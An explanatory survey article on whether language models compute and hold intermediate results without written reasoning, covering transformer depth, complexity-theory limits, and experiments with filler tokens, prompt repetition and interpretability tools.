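# Do language models improvise a working memory? The reported cases and how well they are established

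## What a language model can compute in one pass, and what it has for memory

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, in which every piece of text passes through the same stack of layers. The design has no component set aside for storing intermediate results. Several research groups have nevertheless reported that these models work out such results, keep them inside the network and use them later in the same task, much as a person does when multiplying two numbers in their head. Psychologists call this working memory in people. For a language model, the term can be defined by its function, as information that the model works out during a task, holds, and uses in a later step.

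Nested arithmetic gives an example. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a set of experiments on models that must answer without written reasoning, used machine-generated sums such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where the double slash stands for division rounded down. On paper one would multiply −35 by 23 to get −805, divide by 30 and round down to −27, multiply by −68 to get 1,836, take that from −65 to get −1,901, and take that in turn from 133, the value of the first bracket. The answer is 2,034. The models had to give the final number at once, with no working. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 46.8% of such sums, which have five to seven operations each, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 53.2%. Neither model wrote down a single intermediate value, so whatever took the place of the paper was inside the network.

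### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally describes the computation. Each token becomes a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the sum of one vector for the token itself and one for its position in the text. Each layer then updates these vectors in two stages.

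Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value. Position i compares its query q with the key k of every position j that it can see, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum runs over all visible positions m. The other stage, the feed-forward stage, works on each position by itself and exchanges nothing. Both stages add their result to what is already there:

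yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = yᵢ + FeedForward(yᵢ)

Because of these additions, the vector at a position behaves like a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. An early layer can add a representation of −805, and a later layer can read it if nothing in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

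In models that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and the positions before it. The keys and values at earlier positions therefore stay the same when new text arrives, and the software can store them instead of recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, has an entry for every layer at every position, and each layer uses only the entries from the same layer. For example, layer 30 at a new position can use what earlier positions had computed by the time they entered layer 30, but not what they computed in layer 60.

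### Where a transformer can keep information

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, distinguishes memory in a model's parameters, memory in its context window, and external stores attached to it. To follow a calculation, it helps to divide memory a little differently, into four stores that a transformer has by design.

The weights are the numbers that training sets. They hold lasting knowledge, such as the multiplication table, but they don't change while the model answers, so they can't store intermediate results. The context is the text the model reads, including the question, any instructions and the conversation so far. The cache holds the internal results the model computed while reading that text. Every token the model writes joins the context, so if it writes out its reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought), it can reread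 each intermediate result. The residual stream carries results up through the layers at one position during one pass, and only the cache keeps a trace of it afterward.

Liang and colleagues call the context window, together with the cache that implements it, the working memory of a language model. This is a reasonable name for a container, but it does not settle whether a model has working memory in the functional sense, because a cache can hold a very long prompt without holding a single value that the model derived and will need again. The cache also makes storage "in places nobody built for the purpose" less mysterious. Engineers built it so that later positions could use the results of earlier ones, but they did not specify which results would be stored, at which positions, or in what form. If a model does improvise a memory, that memory is a way of using the available positions that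 arose during training.

### Serial depth

The sum above has six operations, but only five must be done in sequence, because the first bracket can be worked out at any time. The sum therefore has a serial depth of five, which is the length of its longest chain of steps where each step needs the result of the one before. A network also has a serial depth, which in a transformer is determined by the layers.

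Inserting 300 tokens without content, such as dots, between the question and the answer gives an 80-layer model 24,000 extra layer computations, because each new position runs through all 80 layers. The model processes these positions in parallel. Information moves between positions only in a layer's attention stage, and each move takes it up one layer, so any path from the question to the answer still ends after 80 layers. The extra tokens therefore add parallel computation without lengthening the model's longest chain of sequential steps. Filler text does raise the scores of some models, and in a standard transformer that gain has to come from the extra parallel computation.

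If the same model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and reads each one back, the amount of extra computation is the same, but the token produced at layer 80 of one column becomes the input to layer 1 of the next. The chain can grow by 80 layers with every token, up to 24,000 layers before the answer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that a transformer can pass information from later layers to earlier ones only through the tokens it writes. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token carries about 17 bits, while a residual stream holds thousands of numbers. To make −805 available to the early layers again, the model has to spell it out or encode it in some other choice of words.

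The number of layers is only a rough measure of depth, because each layer contains many operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind translate the network into a circuit of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers. They define the network's depth as the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. (Without the limit on size, a huge lookup table would make every function shallow.) Much of the depth comes from sums, since adding n numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes log₂ n rounds. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so the reported figures are upper bounds. At their maximum text lengths, the bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family and 11,662 for the largest. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T, where T is the number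 of tokens. Longer text adds depth because attention has more to sum over, but the increase is negligible. Going from 1,000 to 1,300 tokens adds about eight steps to some 11,500.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar count. They find that depth closely follows the number of layers across open-weight models, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. No open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 steps by their measure. Developers have lengthened chains of computation mostly by letting models write more.

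The depth calculation is different for some other architectures. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Models with latent reasoning feed a vector from the top of the stack back in at the bottom without turning it into a token, so their hidden chain can grow at every step. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers the reaction to reports that OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, uses "recurrent depth", while *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats the model's architecture as rumour. Sheffield and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra's depth in one pass is still bounded, though by a larger number than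 the 80 in the example.

### What fixed depth rules out, and what written steps add

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem needs, turns these observations into theorems. The class that matters most here is TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when their size grows only polynomially with the input and their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, each over any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The central result on transformers that answer without written steps is an inclusion:

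fixed-depth transformers ⊆ TC⁰

The proof, as Kolaitis and Sengupta sketch it, replaces each operation in each layer with a small circuit and connects the circuits, so a constant number of layers gives a circuit of constant depth. It assumes that the number of layers does not grow with the input length n, and that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, in most versions on the order of log n bits. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved the inclusion under a much looser limit, with precision that grows polynomially with n. More precise arithmetic therefore seems unlikely to let a practical model compute anything outside TC0.

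Chiang lists the addition, multiplication and division of long integers as problems in TC⁰, and even the product of n numbers. Problems that require a long chain of dependent decisions probably lie outside it. Two examples are deciding whether a nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true, and simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine, a device that updates one of finitely many states with every symbol it reads. Following a long series of swaps among five objects is a task of the second type. Both problems are complete for a class called NC¹, which means that a TC⁰ solution to either would make the two classes equal. Most theorists expect that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Some limits do not depend on that conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Binghui Peng and colleagues proved in December 2024 that multilayer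 transformers cannot solve certain complicated tasks of composition, in which the answer to one question is needed for the next. Peng adds that a larger model can solve harder problems of this sort, but that it fails again if the problems grow as well.

Empty positions also increase what a transformer can compute in one pass, but only up to TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision can express everything in TC⁰ if they are given enough empty positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives the matching upper bound, showing that with polynomially many of these positions, such transformers can express nothing outside TC⁰.

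Written steps can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can decide with t(n) written steps, and TIME(t(n)) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide in time proportional to t(n). They prove

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME′(t(n)² + n²)

where the prime allows for extra logarithmic factors. The consequences depend on how many steps the model may write.

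| Written steps for an input of length n | What fixed-depth transformers can then decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| On the order of log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can decide, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) |

The entry for log n comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. Merrill and Sabharwal's own bound there was somewhat looser, and they could name no concrete problem on which so few steps would help. More recently Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that the returns never run out. For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

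CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

so that a slightly larger allowance of written steps always brings new problems into reach.

The proof of the left-hand inclusion shows how a transformer can use the text so far as memory. A Turing machine keeps its data on a tape and moves a reading head along it. The transformer has no tape, so in the construction each token it writes records the machine's new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved in one step. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer uses attention to add up all earlier moves, which gives the head's position. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position and reads the symbol written there.

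This construction needs idealised parts, including attention that spreads evenly over the best matches and a slightly generalised form of normalisation (the rescaling of vectors between layers). The upper bounds hold without them. A more serious reservation is that all these theorems concern how power grows with input length in the worst case, and whether suitable weights exist. They do not determine what 80 layers can do on one problem of one size. General nested arithmetic is at least as hard as evaluating nested logical formulas, so no fixed-depth transformer is likely to handle every such sum in a single pass. But 80 layers leave ample room for a sum with a chain of five steps, and a model that gets it right in one pass does not contradict the theorems.

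### What "beyond its design" can mean

Reports of improvised memory tend to suggest that the model has gone beyond its design, and the phrase runs together some very different claims.

No model can compute something its architecture cannot express, because a trained transformer is one setting of the weights that the architecture allows. If a model seems to exceed a limit from complexity theory, there must be another explanation. For example, the problem may be small enough for the available layers, or the model may solve most cases of a problem when the theorem concerns all of them.

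The phrase could also mean that the model does something its architecture permits but ordinary training doesn't produce. This is a substantial, empirical claim. Multiplication is the standard example. It lies in TC⁰, so transformers with enough width or padding can express it for numbers of any length. Yet Quanta Magazine reports that when Nouha Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, the model did very well on problems like those in its training data but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one. GPT-3 is very old, so the figure doesn't show how well current models multiply, but it does illustrate that training can fail to find weights that exist in principle. If a new training method makes a model keep its partial products and multiply correctly, that model has gone beyond its design in a meaningful sense.

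Finally, the phrase could mean only that nobody intended the behaviour, which is nearly always true and so tells us little. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "AI is grown, more than designed" in a post covered by Tom's Hardware in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Engineers choose the layers, the data and the training objective. Training determines the rest, including where a model keeps a carried digit and where it keeps the capital of France.

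### Three grades of evidence

Experiments vary widely in how strong their evidence is on whether a model holds an intermediate result, which is a separate question from whether anyone intended it to.

A correct answer is the weakest evidence that a model has a working memory, and may not even show that the model calculated. The experiments on nested sums included a search for suitable competition problems. On several well-known collections, Claude Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% right without any written reasoning, and its chance of solving a problem was unrelated to the problem's difficulty. The model had probably been trained on these problems. Freshly generated sums avoid this, but a correct answer still doesn't show that anything in the network represented an intermediate result such as −805, since the model may have divided up the calculation in a way that no person would.

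Better evidence is that the intermediate value can be decoded from the network's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to read a given quantity from that activity. Suppose a probe recovers −805 from the vector at some position after the inner bracket. The network may still not have computed that value. The vector may instead contain −35 and 23, which attention has fetched from earlier in the text, and a probe with thousands of training examples can learn to multiply them itself. Using a very simple probe reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Even if the network did compute −805, it may have reached its answer without using that value. Working memory in the functional sense requires the model to work a value out, hold it and use it. A probe can show at most that the value, or the information needed to compute it, is present.

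The strongest grade of evidence is causal intervention, in which the experimenter changes the internal activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the example, the experimenter would replace the activity that supposedly stands for −805 with the corresponding activity from a sum that begins with −30 × 23, which is −690. If later layers use that value, the model should now answer 1,762 instead of 2,034. The test is convincing because the prediction is exact. Damage to almost any part of a network can spoil an answer, but a random disturbance is unlikely to produce the one wrong number that follows from the swap.

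In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied calculations that a model answers directly. They suppressed the processing of the specific problem in the early layers, let information travel between positions only in a few layers after that, and left all remaining computation to the last token. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of tasks. This is causal evidence that, for those tasks, the model could do without calculations at the earlier positions and finish the work at the last one. It does not identify the intermediate values that the last position held. Establishing those would require exchanging one value for another and checking whether the answer changes to match.

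## Filler text that improves answers without visible reasoning

If a model can use positions in the text as places to work, more positions might help it even when they hold only filler. Researchers test this by putting filler tokens between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots, a count from 1 to 100 or one repeated word. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them. If the model still answers better, the obvious candidate explanation is that it has more room for computation.

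### Early failures and a small model that succeeded

The experiment started as a check on written reasoning. A chain of thought contains useful intermediate statements, but also gives the model more tokens to process before it answers. Replacing the statements with dots leaves only the extra tokens. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, among others, tried this on commercial models in 2023. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with filler as when they answered immediately on common question-answering and mathematics tests. GPT-3 did not benefit either. GPT-4 improved on one collection of school word problems, but little or not at all on other tasks, and the reason remained unclear.

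Such a null result could arise because transformers can't use empty positions at all, because ordinary training doesn't teach them to, or because extra positions don't help with the kind of questions tested. To find out, Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on tasks they had designed to suit filler.

Their main task is called 3SUM. The model reads a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero, where each digit place is added separately and only the last digit of each total counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both come to 10. A systematic way to find them is to add up every pair and check whether the list contains the string that would bring the sum to zero:

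| Pair | Sum | String needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01, 10 | 11 | 99 | No |
| 01, 73 | 74 | 36 | No |
| 01, 27 | 28 | 82 | No |
| 10, 73 | 83 | 27 | Yes |
| 10, 27 | 37 | 73 | Yes |
| 73, 27 | 90 | 10 | Yes |

A transformer can use one dot for each row of this table. In one layer, attention at each dot position fetches two strings, and the model adds them. In the next layer, attention at the same position searches the list for the missing string. The final position then only has to check whether any dot found a match. A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs, so it needs more dots than a list of 4, but it needs no more layers because the rows don't depend on each other. Without the dots, the model has far fewer positions for examining the 220 possible triples.

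Pfau and colleagues trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. On lists of 6 three-digit strings, it learned the task with or without dots. On lists of 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing on this data, even though the models without dots made five times as many passes through the training examples. The researchers also froze a model trained on lists of 14, retrained only its last attention layer, and varied how many of the original 184 dots it could use. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots. A list of 14 has 91 pairs, about half of 184, so this result fits a procedure that adds each pair once. On an easier version of the task that needs no dots, 2% of the dots were enough, so it is unlikely that the retrained layer was solving the task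 by itself.

In a second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but the digits had been shifted by one of ten sets of random offsets. Only the last token of the input revealed which set, so the model couldn't count the pairs while reading the list. The best of five runs scored 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. The filler in this task repeated part of the list between the dots, so the gain may come partly from seeing part of the input again.

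Both results depended on an unusual kind of training. Half of the 3SUM examples had the pair sums written out where the other half had dots, so the training data showed, position by position, what the model could usefully compute. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried training on more natural written solutions, which check one digit place at a time and continue only if the first check succeeds. Each step then depends on the last, and a row of dots can't reproduce that. In eight of nine runs, training on these solutions gave no benefit when the model had only dots. Most reasoning that people write down also has steps that depend on earlier ones, and Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although the architecture allowed it.

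### Which problems extra positions help with

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) describe precisely what such positions add. They start from logical formulas. 3SUM, for example, asks whether this statement is true:

∃i ∃j ∃k : xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10)

with i, j and k all different. The symbol ∃ means "there is some", and the formula has three variables, each of which can stand for any position in the list. The construction assigns one padding position to every combination of values for the variables. For k variables and an input of length n, that makes nᵏ positions. The model first evaluates the basic statement at every position, for that position's own combination. Each further layer then settles one quantifier. To settle "there is some k", attention at each position averages over all positions with the same i and j, and the model checks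 whether the average is above zero. For "for all k" the average has to be one, and for a majority it has to exceed one half.

The number of layers therefore depends on how deeply the formula nests, and the number of extra positions depends on how many variables it has. Formulas with majority quantifiers define exactly the class TC⁰, and Merrill and Sabharwal use this to prove that fixed-depth transformers with enough padding can solve exactly the problems in that class. To solve more while keeping the extra positions empty, a model has to run the same layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions grows as the logarithm of the input length, a padded transformer can evaluate arbitrarily nested logical formulas, a problem that most theorists believe lies outside TC⁰.

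Like the theorem about written steps, the proof relies on an idealised attention that real models can only approximate, and they do so less well as the text gets longer. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* later showed that the exact results are robust to changes in the type of attention, the numerical precision and the width of the network. The theory and the experiments differ more in the amount of padding. With three variables and an input of 100 tokens, the proof needs a million positions, whereas most experiments with language models add a few hundred tokens at most. The 3SUM model used far fewer than n³ dots because attention did the search for the third string. We can't tell from the theorem whether a trained model has found a procedure that needs similarly little padding for some other problem.

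### Gains in models that nobody trained for filler

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, showed that the expectation from the 3SUM work no longer held. His experiments on nested sums supplied the previous section's opening example. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports his finding that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 all benefit from filler without special training, and that the benefit grows smoothly with the filler's length. Repeating the question in place of neutral text also helped. In a companion experiment, he asked questions that chain several facts, each needed to look up the next. On chains of three, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

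Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) repeated the test on 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, using the same kind of nested sum and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, which included filler in the filler conditions. To prevent written reasoning, the experimenters switched off the models' reasoning mode and began each reply themselves with any filler and the word "Answer:", so that the model only had to add the number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, out of 1,000 problems, for eight of the ten models that allow the start of a reply to be written for them.

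| Model | Sums, no filler | Sums, count to 100 | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
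| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Each score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so Opus 4.5's gains are far too large to be due to chance. On the nested sums, only the Anthropic and Google models improve. None of the models with published weights do, although several of them improve on multiplication. Starting accuracy partly explains this pattern, because a model that gets almost every sum wrong may not have a procedure that extra positions could improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the sums right without any filler, which left almost no room to improve. Its figures are less certain, however, because it is one of the three models for which the experimenters could not write the start of the reply.

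Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in open models on other tasks. One is a short system of equations with made-up variable names, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The model has to work out 102, then 81, then 243, and finally 164. With filler, accuracy on these problems rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3, from 18% to 36% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and from 31% to 46% for Kimi K2.5, which had gained nothing on nested sums. So a model that doesn't benefit from filler on one task may still benefit on another.

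The other tasks combine recalled facts. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with filler. On questions that ask for a letter in a name the model must first work out, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana, it rose from 61% to 70%. When the model had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Counting filler turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right on this task, so it must also have turned many right answers wrong. Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable size, improved slightly on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

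The gains on the equations are surprising because solving them takes a chain of dependent steps, and filler cannot lengthen the chain that a model can complete in one pass. The model probably had enough layers for four operations but carried them out unreliably. Even a dependent step has parts that can run in parallel. Multiplying two numbers involves several partial products, for example, and recalling a fact may involve comparing several candidates. Extra positions could make each step more reliable without adding another. This explanation fits the theory, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

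Results for smaller models are more confusing. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted spaces, line breaks, dots and similar characters before the word "Answer:" in models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. With 64 spaces, SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 43% to 53% on a set of science questions, while Qwen2.5-32B went from 95.2% to 95.1%. Jang and colleagues infer that the extra positions make up for a lack of parameters. They also tested checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model from different stages of training. Filler lowered its scores for most of the first stage and began to help slightly only toward the end of pretraining, so filler seems to help only well-trained models.

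The evidence that small models compute anything in these positions is weak. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 43% on questions that mostly have four options. It may be losing points because it handles the answer format badly, and adding spaces might change which letter it favours without the model doing any more work on the question. Gemma-3-4B, the second-smallest model in the study, lost two to three points with spaces on a broader knowledge test. Beyond 1,024 tokens, several models did about as well as guessing.

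### Discarded answers, prompt format and filler the model ignores

When a model writes its own filler, it may include actual reasoning. Discarding those replies can bias the results, because the problems that remain are mostly easy ones the model could answer without reasoning. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to count before answering nested sums, it wrote out reasoning in about 60% of its replies, and its accuracy on the rest was 67%. When they wrote the start of each reply for it, the reasoning almost disappeared and accuracy fell to 57–58%, still above the 46% without filler. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this control, and it reasoned in about 90% of its replies, so its apparent rise from 62% to 92%, the largest in the study, is also the least trustworthy.

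The filler, or the prompt's explanation of it, might also work as an instruction that leads the model to treat the problem as hard. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.5 on multiplication. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, and accuracy was 80.8% when the prompt didn't explain the filler. Putting the same words before the question gave 73.4%, which is within the noise of the score without filler. On nested sums, filler before the question gave 44.2%, slightly below the score without it. Brauer and colleagues also saw no gain on their tasks from filler before the question.

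The filler's placement matters because the model can't use tokens that come before the question to work on it. A general effect of unusual text on the model's behavior should appear whether the filler comes before or after the question. The comparison doesn't rule out every other explanation, because filler after the question also increases the distance between the question and the answer.

The choice of filler also makes a difference, which suggests that the number of positions isn't all that matters. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally when it added a number to a recalled fact, but scrambled sequences left it about ten points lower. The effect on Qwen3.5-397B was much larger. In a local installation, it got 90.6% of the multiplications right without filler but almost none with a list of animals or fruits, because it wrote at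 length instead of giving short answers. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that some fillers change how the model behaves independently of any hidden computation. Such changes can also improve results, so a gain of a few points from one kind of filler is weak evidence until other kinds give the same result. Claude Opus 4.5 does fairly well by this standard, since almost all of the 17 kinds they tried helped it to some extent and none hurt.

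Baherwani and colleagues found direct evidence against hidden computation in one case. In the open-weights model Qwen3-235B, they blocked attention from the filler positions to all the text before them. The model could still read the filler positions when it answered, but those positions received no information from the question. On multiplication without solved examples, the model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with the blocked filler. Almost all of the gain remained, so it can't have come from work on the question at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention.

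This is a gain of three or four points in a model that benefits little from filler in general, so it is weak evidence that the same explanation covers a rise from 31% to 61% in another model. Brauer and colleagues have separate evidence for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They exchanged the contents of filler positions between problems and found that those positions carry information the answer depends on. Nobody outside Anthropic can run either test on Claude Opus 4.5, which has some of the best-controlled gains, so the case for computation in that model is based on accuracy and the position of the filler.

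### Reading the question twice

Repeating the question can help by giving the model more context for each part of the prompt, which has little to do with extra room for computation. Each position can draw only on earlier text, so when the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question. When the whole prompt appears a second time, every part of the second copy can draw on all of the first.

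In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this at Google in February and March 2025 on seven models told not to reason. Repetition gave a significant improvement in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and did no significant harm in the rest. Their threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance would have produced about as many losses as wins. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the explanation predicts. They were largest on tasks built to show the effect, such as naming the 25th entry in a list of 50 names when the request comes only after the list, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%. When the models could reason step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often restate the question anyway.

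Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompts with dots to the same length as the repeated version. This did not improve performance, so extra length did not cause the gains from repetition. It also looks like a null result for filler, although one of the seven models was DeepSeek V3, which Brauer and colleagues found to benefit from dots. The two findings are probably compatible, because the tests differed. Leviathan and colleagues used mostly standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, gave no solved examples with filler in them, and told the model to ignore the dots. Brauer and colleagues used problems with a clear intermediate value and showed the model five examples of filler followed by a correct answer.

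*Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question, without the rest of the prompt, did not change scores on three question-answering datasets. Repeated problems are also weaker evidence of working memory than dots. A second copy of a nested sum gives the model more positions to compute at, but it also lets the model process the first number in the copy after seeing the whole expression, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show which one helped. Dots contain nothing to re-read, although the model can still use their positions to look back at the question.

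### Several attempts at once

Extra positions might also let a model try a problem several times in parallel and combine the results, without passing anything from one step of a calculation to the next. Baherwani and colleagues raise a version of this idea after trying to train a model to use filler better. They let Qwen3-235B choose its own filler and rewarded it for correct answers. On multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits within about 30 training steps. Training made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight tries but hardly improved its chance on a single try, and filler gave no lasting advantage when they tested the model afterward. Supervised training on examples also failed. Teaching a large model to use filler seems about as hard as teaching the small ones, even though some models pick up the ability from ordinary training.

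Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the filler lets the model explore several candidate answers within one pass, but they say they have no direct evidence for this. A simpler explanation is that training may only have made the model's answers more varied from one try to the next. To test their idea, they propose keeping the stored results from one stretch of filler and sampling many answers from them. If that stretch contains all the candidates, the sampled answers should reflect them. The filler positions would then be holding alternative final answers rather than intermediate values such as the −805 of the nested sum.

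## What models store at the filler positions

Checking whether filler positions hold intermediate values requires looking inside the model, so researchers need public weights. Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models that benefit from filler without any known training for it. Their conference abstract lists three families of task, and the full paper adds systems of equations. Each task has intermediate values that a person can name, so the researchers knew what to look for. The last two columns of the table give accuracy without and with filler.

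| Task | Example | Hidden values | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 35 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Parallel numeric composition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| String manipulation | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | Chandigarh | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 102, 81 and 243 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

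The researchers gave Kimi K2 easier equations, with smaller constants and every multiplier equal to 2. For the fact-retrieval task, they first asked the model for each fact on its own and dropped any it got wrong more than a quarter of the time. Not knowing the facts therefore doesn't explain most errors on that task.

### Attention from the question to the answer

More attention weight on one part of the text leaves less for the rest. At DeepSeek V3's answer position, 70–90% of the weight goes to the instructions and the solved examples. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, that share drops to 3–4% in the same layer, and the filler receives 13% with ten dots or 18% with a hundred. The filler positions direct 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions direct about a fifth of theirs to earlier filler.

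Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay, in which the answer position gets much of its information about the question through the dots. The attention weights alone don't establish this, because they show where information can flow but not what flows or whether the answer depends on it. Some positions in a transformer attract attention mainly because the weights have to add up to one, and the dots could attract it for the same reason.

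### Reading values with the logit lens

A model converts its final vector into token scores. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer or another position. For example, if the layer 50 vector at one of the dots gives 74 a higher score than any other number, the researchers count tungsten's atomic number as present there. Unlike a probe, the logit lens isn't trained, so it can't have learned to look up 74 from a representation of "tungsten". But it can miss values that the network stores in a form unlike its output.

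With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 244 of 1,000 questions about pairs of elements. In those cases, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it was the top-scoring number 79% of the time. The second was easiest to read at one of the dots, where it scored highest 58% of the time. Before the output layer, the sum was easiest to read at the answer position, one layer from the end, at 89%. Without filler, both atomic numbers were harder to read and did not appear at separate positions. This suggests one way filler could help with such questions, by giving the model somewhere to keep one number while it retrieves the other.

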